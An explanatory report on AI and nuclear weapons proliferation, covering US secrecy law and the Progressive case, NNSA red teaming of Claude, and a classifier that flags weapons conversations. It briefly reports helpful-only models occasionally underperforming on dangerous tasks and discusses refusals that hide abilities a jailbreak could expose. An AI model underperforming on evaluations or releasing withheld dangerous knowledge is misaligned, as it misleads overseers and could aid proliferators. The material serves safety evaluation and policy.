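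But the argument treats a model mainly as a store of its training data, a view that has become hard to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) relays the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The proof could not have been in the training data because it did not yet exist. Allison and Herzog made this reply in 2025, when there was less evidence for it.

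The Nth Country Experiment is also a problem for Khlaaf's argument, because its physicists produced a credible weapon design without classified information. They had the open literature and a good general training in physics, which is roughly what a modern model has.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof. The model can try thousands of ideas and easily find out which ones work. Software is similar because programs can be tested. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) describes how GitHub used AI agents to rebuild a product as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, and he estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. A would-be proliferator could use similar help with simulation software, but would have nothing as dependable as a proof checker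 for verifying its physics.

The gains are more modest in science, where somebody has to run the experiment. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. For a weapons programme, that would mean more designs but no more capacity to build them.

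AI models are also still weak at open-ended work, but they are improving. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model still fell short on most projects, and the test covers only work that a person can do at a computer. But the size of the improvement in 13 months makes poor performance on messy tasks an unreliable barrier to models helping a weapons programme.

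Khlaaf's argument is therefore strong about classified measurements but weak about reasoning. A public model probably does not contain the laboratories' secrets, but it may be able to work out some of what a capable physicist could. Its user would then have to find out by experiment which parts were wrong.

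## Nuclear secrecy law and text written by a machine

US law treated the Nth Country physicists' bomb design as secret, even though they worked from public sources. A language model might now produce a similar design from much the same sources. Congress passed the law in 1946 with human authors in mind, and no court has decided how it applies to text written by a machine.

### What the law restricts

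Most classified information in the United States is classified because an official decided it should be. Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, lets designated officials classify information whose release could damage national security, but only if the government owns or controls the information or it was produced by or for the government. The order therefore doesn't cover a dangerous discovery that a chemist makes independently of the government.

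Restricted Data is a separate category, which Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept in the 1954 Act that replaced it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the regulations that put the Act into practice, defines it as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
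- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. One of those categories, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name.

"All data" includes what a private person works out alone from library books. This is the basis of the born secret doctrine, under which information that fits the definition is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Arvin Quist writes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* (2002), a history of the system, that the government can remove information from the category but not add it. He admits in a footnote that this is not strictly true, because officials still have to decide whether particular information fits the definition.

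An early draft of the 1946 Act restricted only technical know-how and left basic science free, but nobody could draw a clear line between the two. One witness told the Senate that they ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet atomic spying broke while Congress was debating the bill, and the final version covered nearly everything.

The government has since declassified a great deal. The 1954 Act allows it to release anything that would not pose an "undue risk", a looser test than the original one. The Department of Energy now presumes that basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. The department can still classify new information in a field it has declassified, unless that information has spread widely in the open literature.

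Two other sets of rules apply to unclassified information. The first covers Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which is government information, much of it about the design and security of nuclear facilities, that could help someone make a weapon illegally, steal nuclear material or sabotage a site. The second, 10 CFR Part 810, governs American help to foreign nuclear programmes. A company needs the Secretary of Energy's authorisation to share certain nuclear technology with foreigners or give them technical assistance, although a standing authorisation covers much civilian work with friendly countries. Part 810 exempts information that is already public.

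| Category | What it covers | Who decides | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified information | Government information whose release could damage national security | Officials with classification authority, under an executive order | Mainly people to whom the government has given access |
| Restricted Data | All data on nuclear weapons, and on making special nuclear material or using it for energy, unless declassified | Congress, through the definition; the Department of Energy interprets it and declassifies | Anyone, including people who never had access to government secrets |
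| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | Certain unclassified government information on nuclear facilities, their security and weapons | Department of Energy officials | Mainly government bodies, their contractors and others who receive it from them |
| Part 810 technology and assistance | Non-public nuclear technology, and technical help to foreign nuclear programmes | The Secretary of Energy, with the State Department's agreement | People and companies under US jurisdiction |

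A rule that the Department of Energy (2026) issued in May, to take effect in July, makes the regulations on Restricted Data expire after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extends them. If they lapsed, the Act's definition of Restricted Data and its criminal penalties would remain, but the published procedure for applying that definition to private citizens would disappear.

### The Progressive case

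The government has rarely had to enforce the born secret doctrine against private parties, because nearly all of them have done as it asked. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy's predecessor, objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe for *Scientific American*. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request. Quist counts only one lawsuit against somebody who refused.

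That lawsuit arose from an article about secrecy in nuclear weapons production, which *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, commissioned from the freelance journalist Howard Morland in 1978. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. He spent six months visiting weapons facilities and interviewing employees, with the Department of Energy's permission and usually after telling people what he was doing. He combined what he learned with published material to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors hoped that demystifying the weapons would encourage public debate about them.

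A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT who had for years challenged his students to design a workable hydrogen bomb. None had succeeded. He urged the magazine not to publish and, when the editors dismissed the idea, sent the draft to the Department of Energy. In March 1979 officials told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data. The editors said they would publish anyway, and the government sued. Federal judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day, saying he would have to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin.

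The government argued that the article's contents were born secret, so it did not matter that the article was Morland's own work. It accepted that much of the material was public, but said the danger lay in setting out "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson, *AI "Born Secret"?*). It also relied on a section of the Act that lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against anyone about to violate it.

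The magazine's lawyers replied that the article came from the public domain, and that if the Act did allow the government to ban it, the Act was unconstitutional. Theodore Postol, a physicist at one of the department's laboratories, swore that any competent physicist could derive the same information from an encyclopedia article. Bethe gave evidence for the government.

Warren granted a preliminary injunction later that month. He relied on written statements, without letting either side cross-examine the other's experts, and turned down a proposal for an expert panel. The government had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk that other countries would get hydrogen bombs, or get them sooner, not that it would cause an immediate disaster. Warren nevertheless found that publication could cause "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm". That wording echoed the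 test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

He decided by comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". By that reasoning, the government would win almost any case about nuclear weapons, however small the chance of harm, because the worst outcome is so bad.

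The lawsuit then helped spread the information. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's court filings had in effect confirmed that Morland was substantially right, which nobody could have known from unclassified sources. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake had not put them in the public domain.

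In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter set out how much he had deduced from public sources. The government then dropped its case against *The Progressive* as moot, and the magazine published the article in November. The injunction had lasted about six months. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

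The case ended before an appeals court could rule on it, so nobody knows whether the born secret doctrine is constitutional. Warren's ruling was one trial judge's preliminary decision, and it does not bind other courts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The case is still the closest precedent for AI, because Morland put scattered public facts together by hand, and language models do this routinely.

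### A passage nobody meant to write

Suppose a company trains a model only on public text. A user asks the model about nuclear weapons, and it produces a passage that officials would regard as Restricted Data. Neither the company nor the user has ever had access to classified information.

#### Is it classified?

The wording of the Atomic Energy Act probably covers nuclear weapons information in text written by a machine. The Department of Energy defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", as distinct from the medium that holds it, so it should not matter whether a person or a machine produced the sentences. In United States v. Progressive in 1979, the government also argued that drawing on public sources was no defence.

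The regulations make this less certain. They presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides. But if a private party generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Quist dates the first such decision to June 2001, when the Secretary ruled that privately generated information about SILEX, a laser method of separating isotopes, was Restricted Data.

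It is unclear whether the passage is classified before the Secretary signs anything. A prosecutor would say that it was secret from the start and that the signature only confirms this. A defence lawyer would argue that the department has promised to use only one procedure to classify private work, and has not yet used it. The prosecutor's reading fits the Act better, and a cautious company would assume it was right.

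The Secretary could also decide that the passage is not Restricted Data. Under the Department of Energy's criteria, officials must consider whether information would help another country or a terrorist group develop a nuclear weapon. They must also consider whether it is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable people, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they cannot classify it.

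These criteria could conflict when applied to AI-written text. A passage that any good public model will write on request is arguably obvious, but its easy availability might also make it useful to terrorists. An unauthorised release does not automatically declassify information, so the company could not settle the matter by pointing out that the passage was already circulating.

Models also make mistakes, and a passage that was wrong in every important respect might pose no undue risk. But neither the company nor the user could tell whether it was wrong. Asking someone with a clearance would not help, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or comment on the accuracy of suspected secrets they come across in the open literature. This rule is meant to avoid the kind of confirmation that the Argonne scientists complained about.

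#### Who communicated it?

The Act forbids communicating Restricted Data to people not authorised to receive it, but it does not forbid generating it. As Quist observes, this can lead to the odd result that someone creates information and is then not allowed to keep it.

The law has to attach these duties to a person or an organisation, and US courts do not treat software as either. That leaves the user, who asked the question, and the company, which trained and ran the model. If the model was running on the company's servers, the company sent the passage to the user, and a court could naturally treat that as communication. The user would also be communicating the passage if he posted it online.

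The law is harder to apply to an open-weight model. If the user downloaded the model and ran it at home, the passage never left his computer, and the company may not know the passage exists. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) might be born secret if they hold nuclear information that the public could retrieve. If the model stays on the company's servers, where a filter can block some answers, they think perhaps only its outputs would be born secret.

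This is scholars' opinion, and the claim about weights is doubtful. The Act covers documents and other things "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, which might include a file from which someone can extract a secret. But the model in this example may have worked out the passage from ordinary physics when the user asked, rather than having learned it. If that ability made the weights secret, similar reasoning could apply to a well-trained physicist.

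#### What would a prosecutor have to prove?

The statute's main criminal provision has two levels. Someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years for someone who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" the data will be used to do either.

The company did not intend to injure anyone, so its liability depends on whether it had "reason to believe" that harm would result. Zhang and Henderson argue that this standard could be easy to meet. They read Warren as having largely assumed that *The Progressive* had reason to believe its article would do harm once the government had shown that it could. They add that AI companies have publicly predicted such dangers. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to the chemical, biological, radiological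 and nuclear risks it had warned of a year before.

Their argument seems to overstate the companies' legal risk. Warren was deciding whether to stop a publication that the government had specifically warned the editors about, and nobody was on trial. A jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt about what the company knew, and a general warning about future models is weak evidence that it knew about one passage no employee had read. The case against the company would be stronger if it found the passage and left the model running unaltered. If courts did accept the argument, companies that studied and published the risks would be in more legal danger than those that kept quiet.

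Government contractors also commit an offence if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorised person when they know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. This offence requires no expectation of harm, and the maximum penalty is a fine of $12,500. Its wording covers contractors of any federal agency, including several leading AI companies, but a company whose model produced the data without any employee noticing would probably not have acted "knowingly".

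Prosecutions are unlikely in practice. Mark and Scher explain that a public trial risks revealing more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks administratively. Even when a case involves Restricted Data, prosecutors tend to use the Espionage Act rather than the Atomic Energy Act. They did so in 2008 against Ben-Ami Kadish, who had given Israel about 150 documents, some containing Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

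#### What may the company do with it?

An AI company would normally save the conversation, show it to its safety staff and perhaps publish an account of what went wrong. All three could be illegal if the passage is Restricted Data. Companies need a permit to work with such data, and the Department of Energy's *Safeguarding of Restricted Data by Access Permittees* requires the government to approve the buildings where they keep it. Buildings that house ordinary cloud servers would be unlikely to qualify. Showing the passage to a colleague without a clearance, or asking an outside expert whether it was correct, would be another communication of Restricted Data.

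Reporting the passage to the government is clearly the right course, but the company would have to be careful how it did so. Anyone may write to the Office of Classification with a question about its policies, and the Department of Energy promises to try to reply within 60 days and not to punish people for asking. But that procedure was designed for questions about the rules, and a company should not put a suspected bomb design in an ordinary letter or email. It would be safer to tell the government only that the passage exists and let officials with clearances collect it.

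Zhang and Henderson note that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, could subpoena a developer to examine its model's outputs without waiting to be invited. They also want the government to publish a clear process for everyone, since private contacts with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers. They are surely right on this point, because a small company that found the passage would currently need a specialist lawyer just to learn whether it could keep its own logs.

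#### Could a court order the company to suppress it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, meaning orders that stop speech before it happens. Under the Pentagon Papers test, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The Supreme Court has never considered whether a model's answer counts as speech, so the question is unsettled.

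Mark and Scher expect courts to protect model outputs as an extension of the user's speech, partly because the First Amendment also protects people's right to hear things. They do not expect courts to give the model itself any rights. They think protecting outputs would still leave room for regulation. In their view, a licensing scheme for releasing models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, while a ban on publishing classified AI research would face a much harder test.

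If the user tried to publish the passage, an order to stop him would closely resemble the one against *The Progressive*. The government would have a better chance than in most prior restraint cases, since it can point to what nuclear weapons have done. But it would still have to explain why the damage would be immediate when the history of weapons programmes suggests that a reader would need years and a supply of fissile material to use the passage. Warren did not press the government on this point, but another judge might.

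An order against one user would also achieve little, because the model could write the passage again for someone else. The government would do better to make the company block such answers, and it would probably have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher think courts would ask whether such a rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

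An order against releasing the weights might be even easier to defend. Mark and Scher doubt that weights are protected speech, because they instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. They also cite a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and a federal court refused to dismiss the charges. All of this is informed prediction, and none of these cases involved a language model.

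The Act might also limit what states can regulate. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already regulate nuclear information so completely that parts of a state law like this would be invalid. No court has tested that argument on AI either.

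### Rules outside the United States

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which 48 governments coordinate their nuclear exports, has guidelines that cover technology as well as equipment. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export law. They exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. They concern transfers between countries, so if a model and its user were in the same country, the guidelines would not normally cover what the model wrote, even if it was dangerous.

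British law does apply to private citizens at home. The Atomic Energy Act 1946 makes it an offence to communicate information without permission if you know that it describes an atomic energy plant or the processes used there, unless the information has already lawfully reached the public. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 also makes it an offence to disclose something that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if you intend that result or are reckless about it.

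Both offences depend on the state of mind of the person who discloses the information, and neither makes information secret from the moment it exists. A British prosecutor considering the same hypothetical passage would therefore have to start by establishing what somebody at the company knew when the model answered.

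## Testing models against secrets their developers may not see

Testing whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon requires asking it hard questions and judging the answers. AI companies mostly lack the knowledge to judge them, and US secrecy law makes that knowledge hard to get.

### Why a company cannot test alone

Many of the facts that separate a workable nuclear weapon design from a merely plausible one are classified, so testers often can't look up whether a model's answer is right, as they could with a question about tax law. A physicist on the company's staff would notice gross errors but have to guess about the rest. The Nth Country physicists were in the same position until people with access to the secrets judged their design.

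Hiring a former weapons designer would only partly solve the problem. She could recognise a correct answer, but she could not confirm it to colleagues who lacked clearances. If the model did well, the transcript could be Restricted Data. The company might then have no right to keep it, which would make the most alarming results the hardest to study or share.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in August 2025 that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes proliferation risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. The government has that information and staff cleared to see it, but it does not own the leading commercial models, and their developers know more about how to get good results from them.

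### The NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic dates the start of its partnership with the NNSA to April 2024 in its August 2025 announcement, but to February 2024 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the company tested that model. The first model the NNSA tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, came out in March 2024, so perhaps the two sides reached an agreement in February and started testing in April, but that is a guess.

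Nobody may type classified information into the commercial servers where Claude normally runs, so Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and the NNSA tested it in a Top Secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, from November 2024, reports that Anthropic believes no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. The secure setting protects the questions as well as the answers, because a proliferator would learn from the weapons experts' questions which problems matter.

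Inside, NNSA staff carried out red teaming, in which experts try to get harmful output from a model, to find out whether people could misuse Claude for purposes such as developing weapons. They began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025. The public had been using Claude 3.5 Sonnet since June 2024, so a bad result would have come too late to stop its release, though it could have led Anthropic to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

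Anthropic says the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with it, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not publish the results. After about a year of red teaming, the NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators written at a low enough level of classification to share. Anthropic used them to build a classifier that flags worrying conversations.

If the NNSA told Anthropic which of Claude's answers were correct, it would reveal the secrets one answer at a time, whereas an overall score reveals much less. The organizers of the Nth Country Experiment limited feedback to their physicists for much the same reason.

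Developers usually improve a safeguard by reading the conversations in which it failed and working out what went wrong. Anthropic's staff could not read those conversations, so they had to rely on the NNSA's guidance about what to fix.

### Turning a pilot into a government programme

In October 2024, while the pilot was running, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test models in classified settings. He asked the department, acting mainly through the NNSA, to develop the ability to test quickly and systematically whether models add to nuclear and radiological risks. This work was to include automated tests, tools for human red teaming, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models into secure facilities.

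The memorandum also assigned the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, to lead voluntary, unclassified testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It explicitly left nuclear risk to the Energy Department. The Institute had already signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models for national security risks before release.

In November 2024 the Institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, to bring the agencies together. Its first members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. It covered nuclear and radiological security, as well as biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. This was sensible, because the experts in testing models worked in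 different departments from the experts in weapons.

Many of the testing partnerships survived the change of president, though Axios had questioned at the time whether they would. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In February 2026, before its break with the federal government later that year, Anthropic still described its NNSA partnership in the present tense. CAISI announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and an executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models.

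Because of this division of labour, a company can have a CAISI agreement even if nobody has tested its models for nuclear risk. For example, Anthropic reports that CAISI spent a week red teaming Claude Opus 4.6 with other government partners, but the work Anthropic describes was on biology.

Testing is also voluntary, so the NNSA needs a company's cooperation to examine a model that the company keeps on its own servers. The NNSA can download an open-weight model without permission and test it as much as it likes, but a bad result is less useful because neither the agency nor the developer can recall the model.

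### What the companies' own documents say

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers nuclear and radiological risk in one paragraph. The company runs no internal evaluations of this risk and relies on the NNSA. The same card describes a trial in which 20 biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to plan novel laboratory work. Those using Claude scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. The card also gives the results of about ten other biology evaluations.

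This imbalance affects one of the card's main conclusions. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of its CBRN-4 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which a model would cross if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Among proliferators, expert advice would probably matter most to states with some resources, so this threshold best fitted the nuclear case. But all the test results Anthropic presents to support its judgement are about biology, so readers can't check the nuclear part for themselves.

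Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped radiological and nuclear risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not explain the change and suggests that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophic harm.

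If they are right, Anthropic presumably thinks its models would contribute little to a nuclear explosion, since the explosion itself would clearly be catastrophic. That would fit the Frontier Model Forum's conclusion, published a month earlier, that the main bottleneck is access to nuclear material.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, as of July 2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The last is a partial exception to the omission of nuclear weapons. It covers models that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security, and Anthropic lists "weapons development" as an example. But for this threshold, the company currently evaluates only whether its models can automate AI research, which it considers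 easier to assess.

Anthropic also wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's transparency law. When Anthropic introduced the framework, it listed nuclear and radiological threats among those covered. So although Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from its main voluntary policy, it may still cover them under this framework.

They are hard to find in Anthropic's more recent system cards. The card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, summarises the risks under two headings, autonomy and chemical and biological weapons. The new classifiers it describes cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and the development of rival AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, is more than 200 pages long and has no section on nuclear risk. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's *Introducing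 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through that model's system card in order and has a heading for biological threats but none for nuclear ones, though he concentrates on what is new.

The NNSA may still be testing Claude, since Anthropic could have kept the arrangement and stopped writing about it. But the change in policy affects what would happen after a bad result. Under the old policy, the NNSA's findings could have helped show that a model had crossed a threshold that required stronger safeguards, whereas the current policy has no nuclear threshold.

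Other large developers also gave nuclear risk less emphasis than biological risk in the frameworks they published in 2025. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework moved nuclear and radiological risk from its "tracked" categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, to a list of areas for further research. Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for nuclear ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework included nuclear weapons in the misuse its safeguards should prevent, but the benchmarks it relied on tested biology, chemistry and hacking.

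The pattern has two plausible explanations. Companies may believe that fissile material is the real barrier. Or, regardless of how dangerous the models are, companies may be more likely to set a threshold for biology because they can measure the risk by testing with outside experts, and can publish the results.

### Khlaaf's objection to the tests

Heidy Khlaaf's argument that a model cannot reveal secrets it never learned also applies to the testing. The AI Now Institute, where she works, summarises her view of Anthropic's nuclear safeguards as "both a magic trick and security theater". Her point is that if the NNSA's experts questioned Claude at length and got nothing dangerous, they could not conclude from this that the model was safe or that their prompts had covered the subject well. A model with no sensitive nuclear knowledge would give the same result whether the prompts were good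 or bad. The result would also be weak evidence about a later model with different training.

She is right that such a result is ambiguous. The model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and refuse to give it, in which case someone who gets past the refusal will find it. In its biology trials, Anthropic mostly avoids this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse. Anthropic does not say in the Opus 4.6 card which version the NNSA tested. It found that even the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks.

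The tests may also not have shown everything the model can do. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with Anthropic's standard software. Ordinary users can give a model web search and other tools, which a Top Secret network might not provide. If the NNSA tested Claude without these tools, it may have underestimated what a member of the public could do with it.

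How reassuring an empty result should be depends on how likely the testers were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model could give serious help. If the testers would notice such an ability 90% of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would notice it only half the time, it falls to 11%. In general, for a starting probability p and a detection rate d, the remaining probability is:

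p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The NNSA may have a reasonable idea of its detection rate, but outsiders have none, and they do not know whether the test found anything.

The usual reply to Khlaaf is that one test is only a baseline, and repeated tests are meant to catch change. If the same experts ask each new model the same questions, they should notice when the answers start to improve. This answers her point about later models well, and recent experience in biology supports it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was not consistently useful for creative or novel biology problems. By June, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons, so a four-month-old test result would have been badly out of date.

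Repeated testing only works if testers can keep up, however. The NNSA's pilot covered two models in about ten months. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic released at least seven models in its Opus and Fable lines alone. A small group of cleared experts could hardly spend a year on each, which is presumably why the 2024 memorandum asked for automated tests. Also, if testers compare each model only with the last one, a series of small improvements can hide the crossing of an important threshold. Anthropic warns of this "frog-boiling effect" in one of its biology evaluations.

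The reply also doesn't address Khlaaf's point about the prompts. If the questions miss what matters, repeating them every few months won't fix that. One way to check them would be to see whether the red team can extract sensitive knowledge from a model that definitely has it. If the team can, finding nothing in another model would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks such knowledge. The weapons laboratories are well placed to run this check, since they already run commercial models on classified computers and could train one on secret documents. Anthropic doesn't mention such a check in its account of the partnership.

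Secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to raise these objections in detail. Anthropic used to treat an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in its virus protocol trial as an important sign of growing capability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach, and explained that the new figure better represented the practical bottlenecks. That explanation may well be right, and because it is public, a sceptical biologist can dispute it. If the NNSA made a similar change to a test of a model's nuclear knowledge, the public would not know, and Anthropic might not either.

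### Unclassified stand-ins

A company can avoid some of these problems by testing a model on related knowledge that is not secret. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model with multiple-choice questions, including more than 200 on nuclear engineering and proliferation, with many taken from educational sources. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that it could not properly assess some steps in weapons development without classified information or Restricted Data, and that a comprehensive assessment would require the Department of Energy's help.

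Tests like these are inexpensive, and a company can run them on every model and publish the scores. They are most informative when a model does badly, because a model that cannot manage undergraduate reactor physics is unlikely to be much use to a weapons programme. A high score is much harder to interpret, because a good physics student would also do well and most physics students could not design a bomb.

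SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a substitute for questions about novel weapons. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of them, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic calls the questions "weak proxies" and says it is unclear what a passing score should be. It also found that its automated biology tests for the higher threshold had become too easy to rule anything out, so it relied mainly on human trials and expert red teaming. Unclassified nuclear questions would probably also become too easy as models improve, and the company would then need the NNSA again.

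Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what slowed down real weapons programmes, such as the difficulty of noticing that an experiment has gone wrong or of keeping a complicated project going for years. A better test would repeat the Nth Country Experiment with two groups of young physicists and give only one group a model. That would measure uplift directly, at least for design. It would also produce bomb designs, so the participants would need clearances, as Dobson and Selden did, and the government would probably classify the results.

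A good unclassified test is also hard to design because the more closely it resembles the secret problem, the more it reveals about that problem. Only someone with a clearance can reliably say which ordinary engineering tasks are the best substitutes for the classified steps, and publishing the choice would point a proliferator towards those steps. The Department of Energy evidently had a similar worry about the Nth Country bibliography.

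The industry seems to accept this. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to give member companies a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards, but the Forum will publish material only after careful expert review. Its members could therefore have better tests than OpenAI's multiple-choice questions but be unable to show anyone else the questions or scores.

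## The classifier that flags nuclear weapons conversations

Testing can show that a model might help a proliferator, but not whether anyone is using it that way. Finding out requires monitoring what people ask, and Claude has far too many users for staff to read their conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that would do most of this monitoring. The classifier is a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

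### How Anthropic and the NNSA built it

The NNSA used its red teaming of Claude to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list contained nothing too secret to share with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier that can label queries in real time.

A weapons expert reading a conversation could use everything she knew, including secrets. The list can include only the part of her judgement that she can explain without revealing those secrets, so the classifier is presumably cruder than she would be. But the classifier can run on commercial servers and check far more conversations than she could.

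Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, invented for the test. Asking the NNSA's experts to check the classifier's labels on real conversations would have meant showing users' chats to a national security agency, and the NNSA could not simply share its classified work. The NNSA supplied some examples, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of concerning and benign prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300.

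Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched each prompt's correct label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the process.

Neither side disclosed much in this exchange. When the NNSA agreed that a question sounded like weapons development, it revealed only roughly where it drew the line, which the indicators had already shown. Confirming an answer would have revealed more. The NNSA could see how the classifier behaved without reading anything a Claude user had written. Anthropic says bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work.

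Synthetic prompts also have drawbacks. The NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test, so a good score shows that the classifier applies the NNSA's criteria well, but not that the criteria are complete. Outsiders cannot check the criteria because they are not public.

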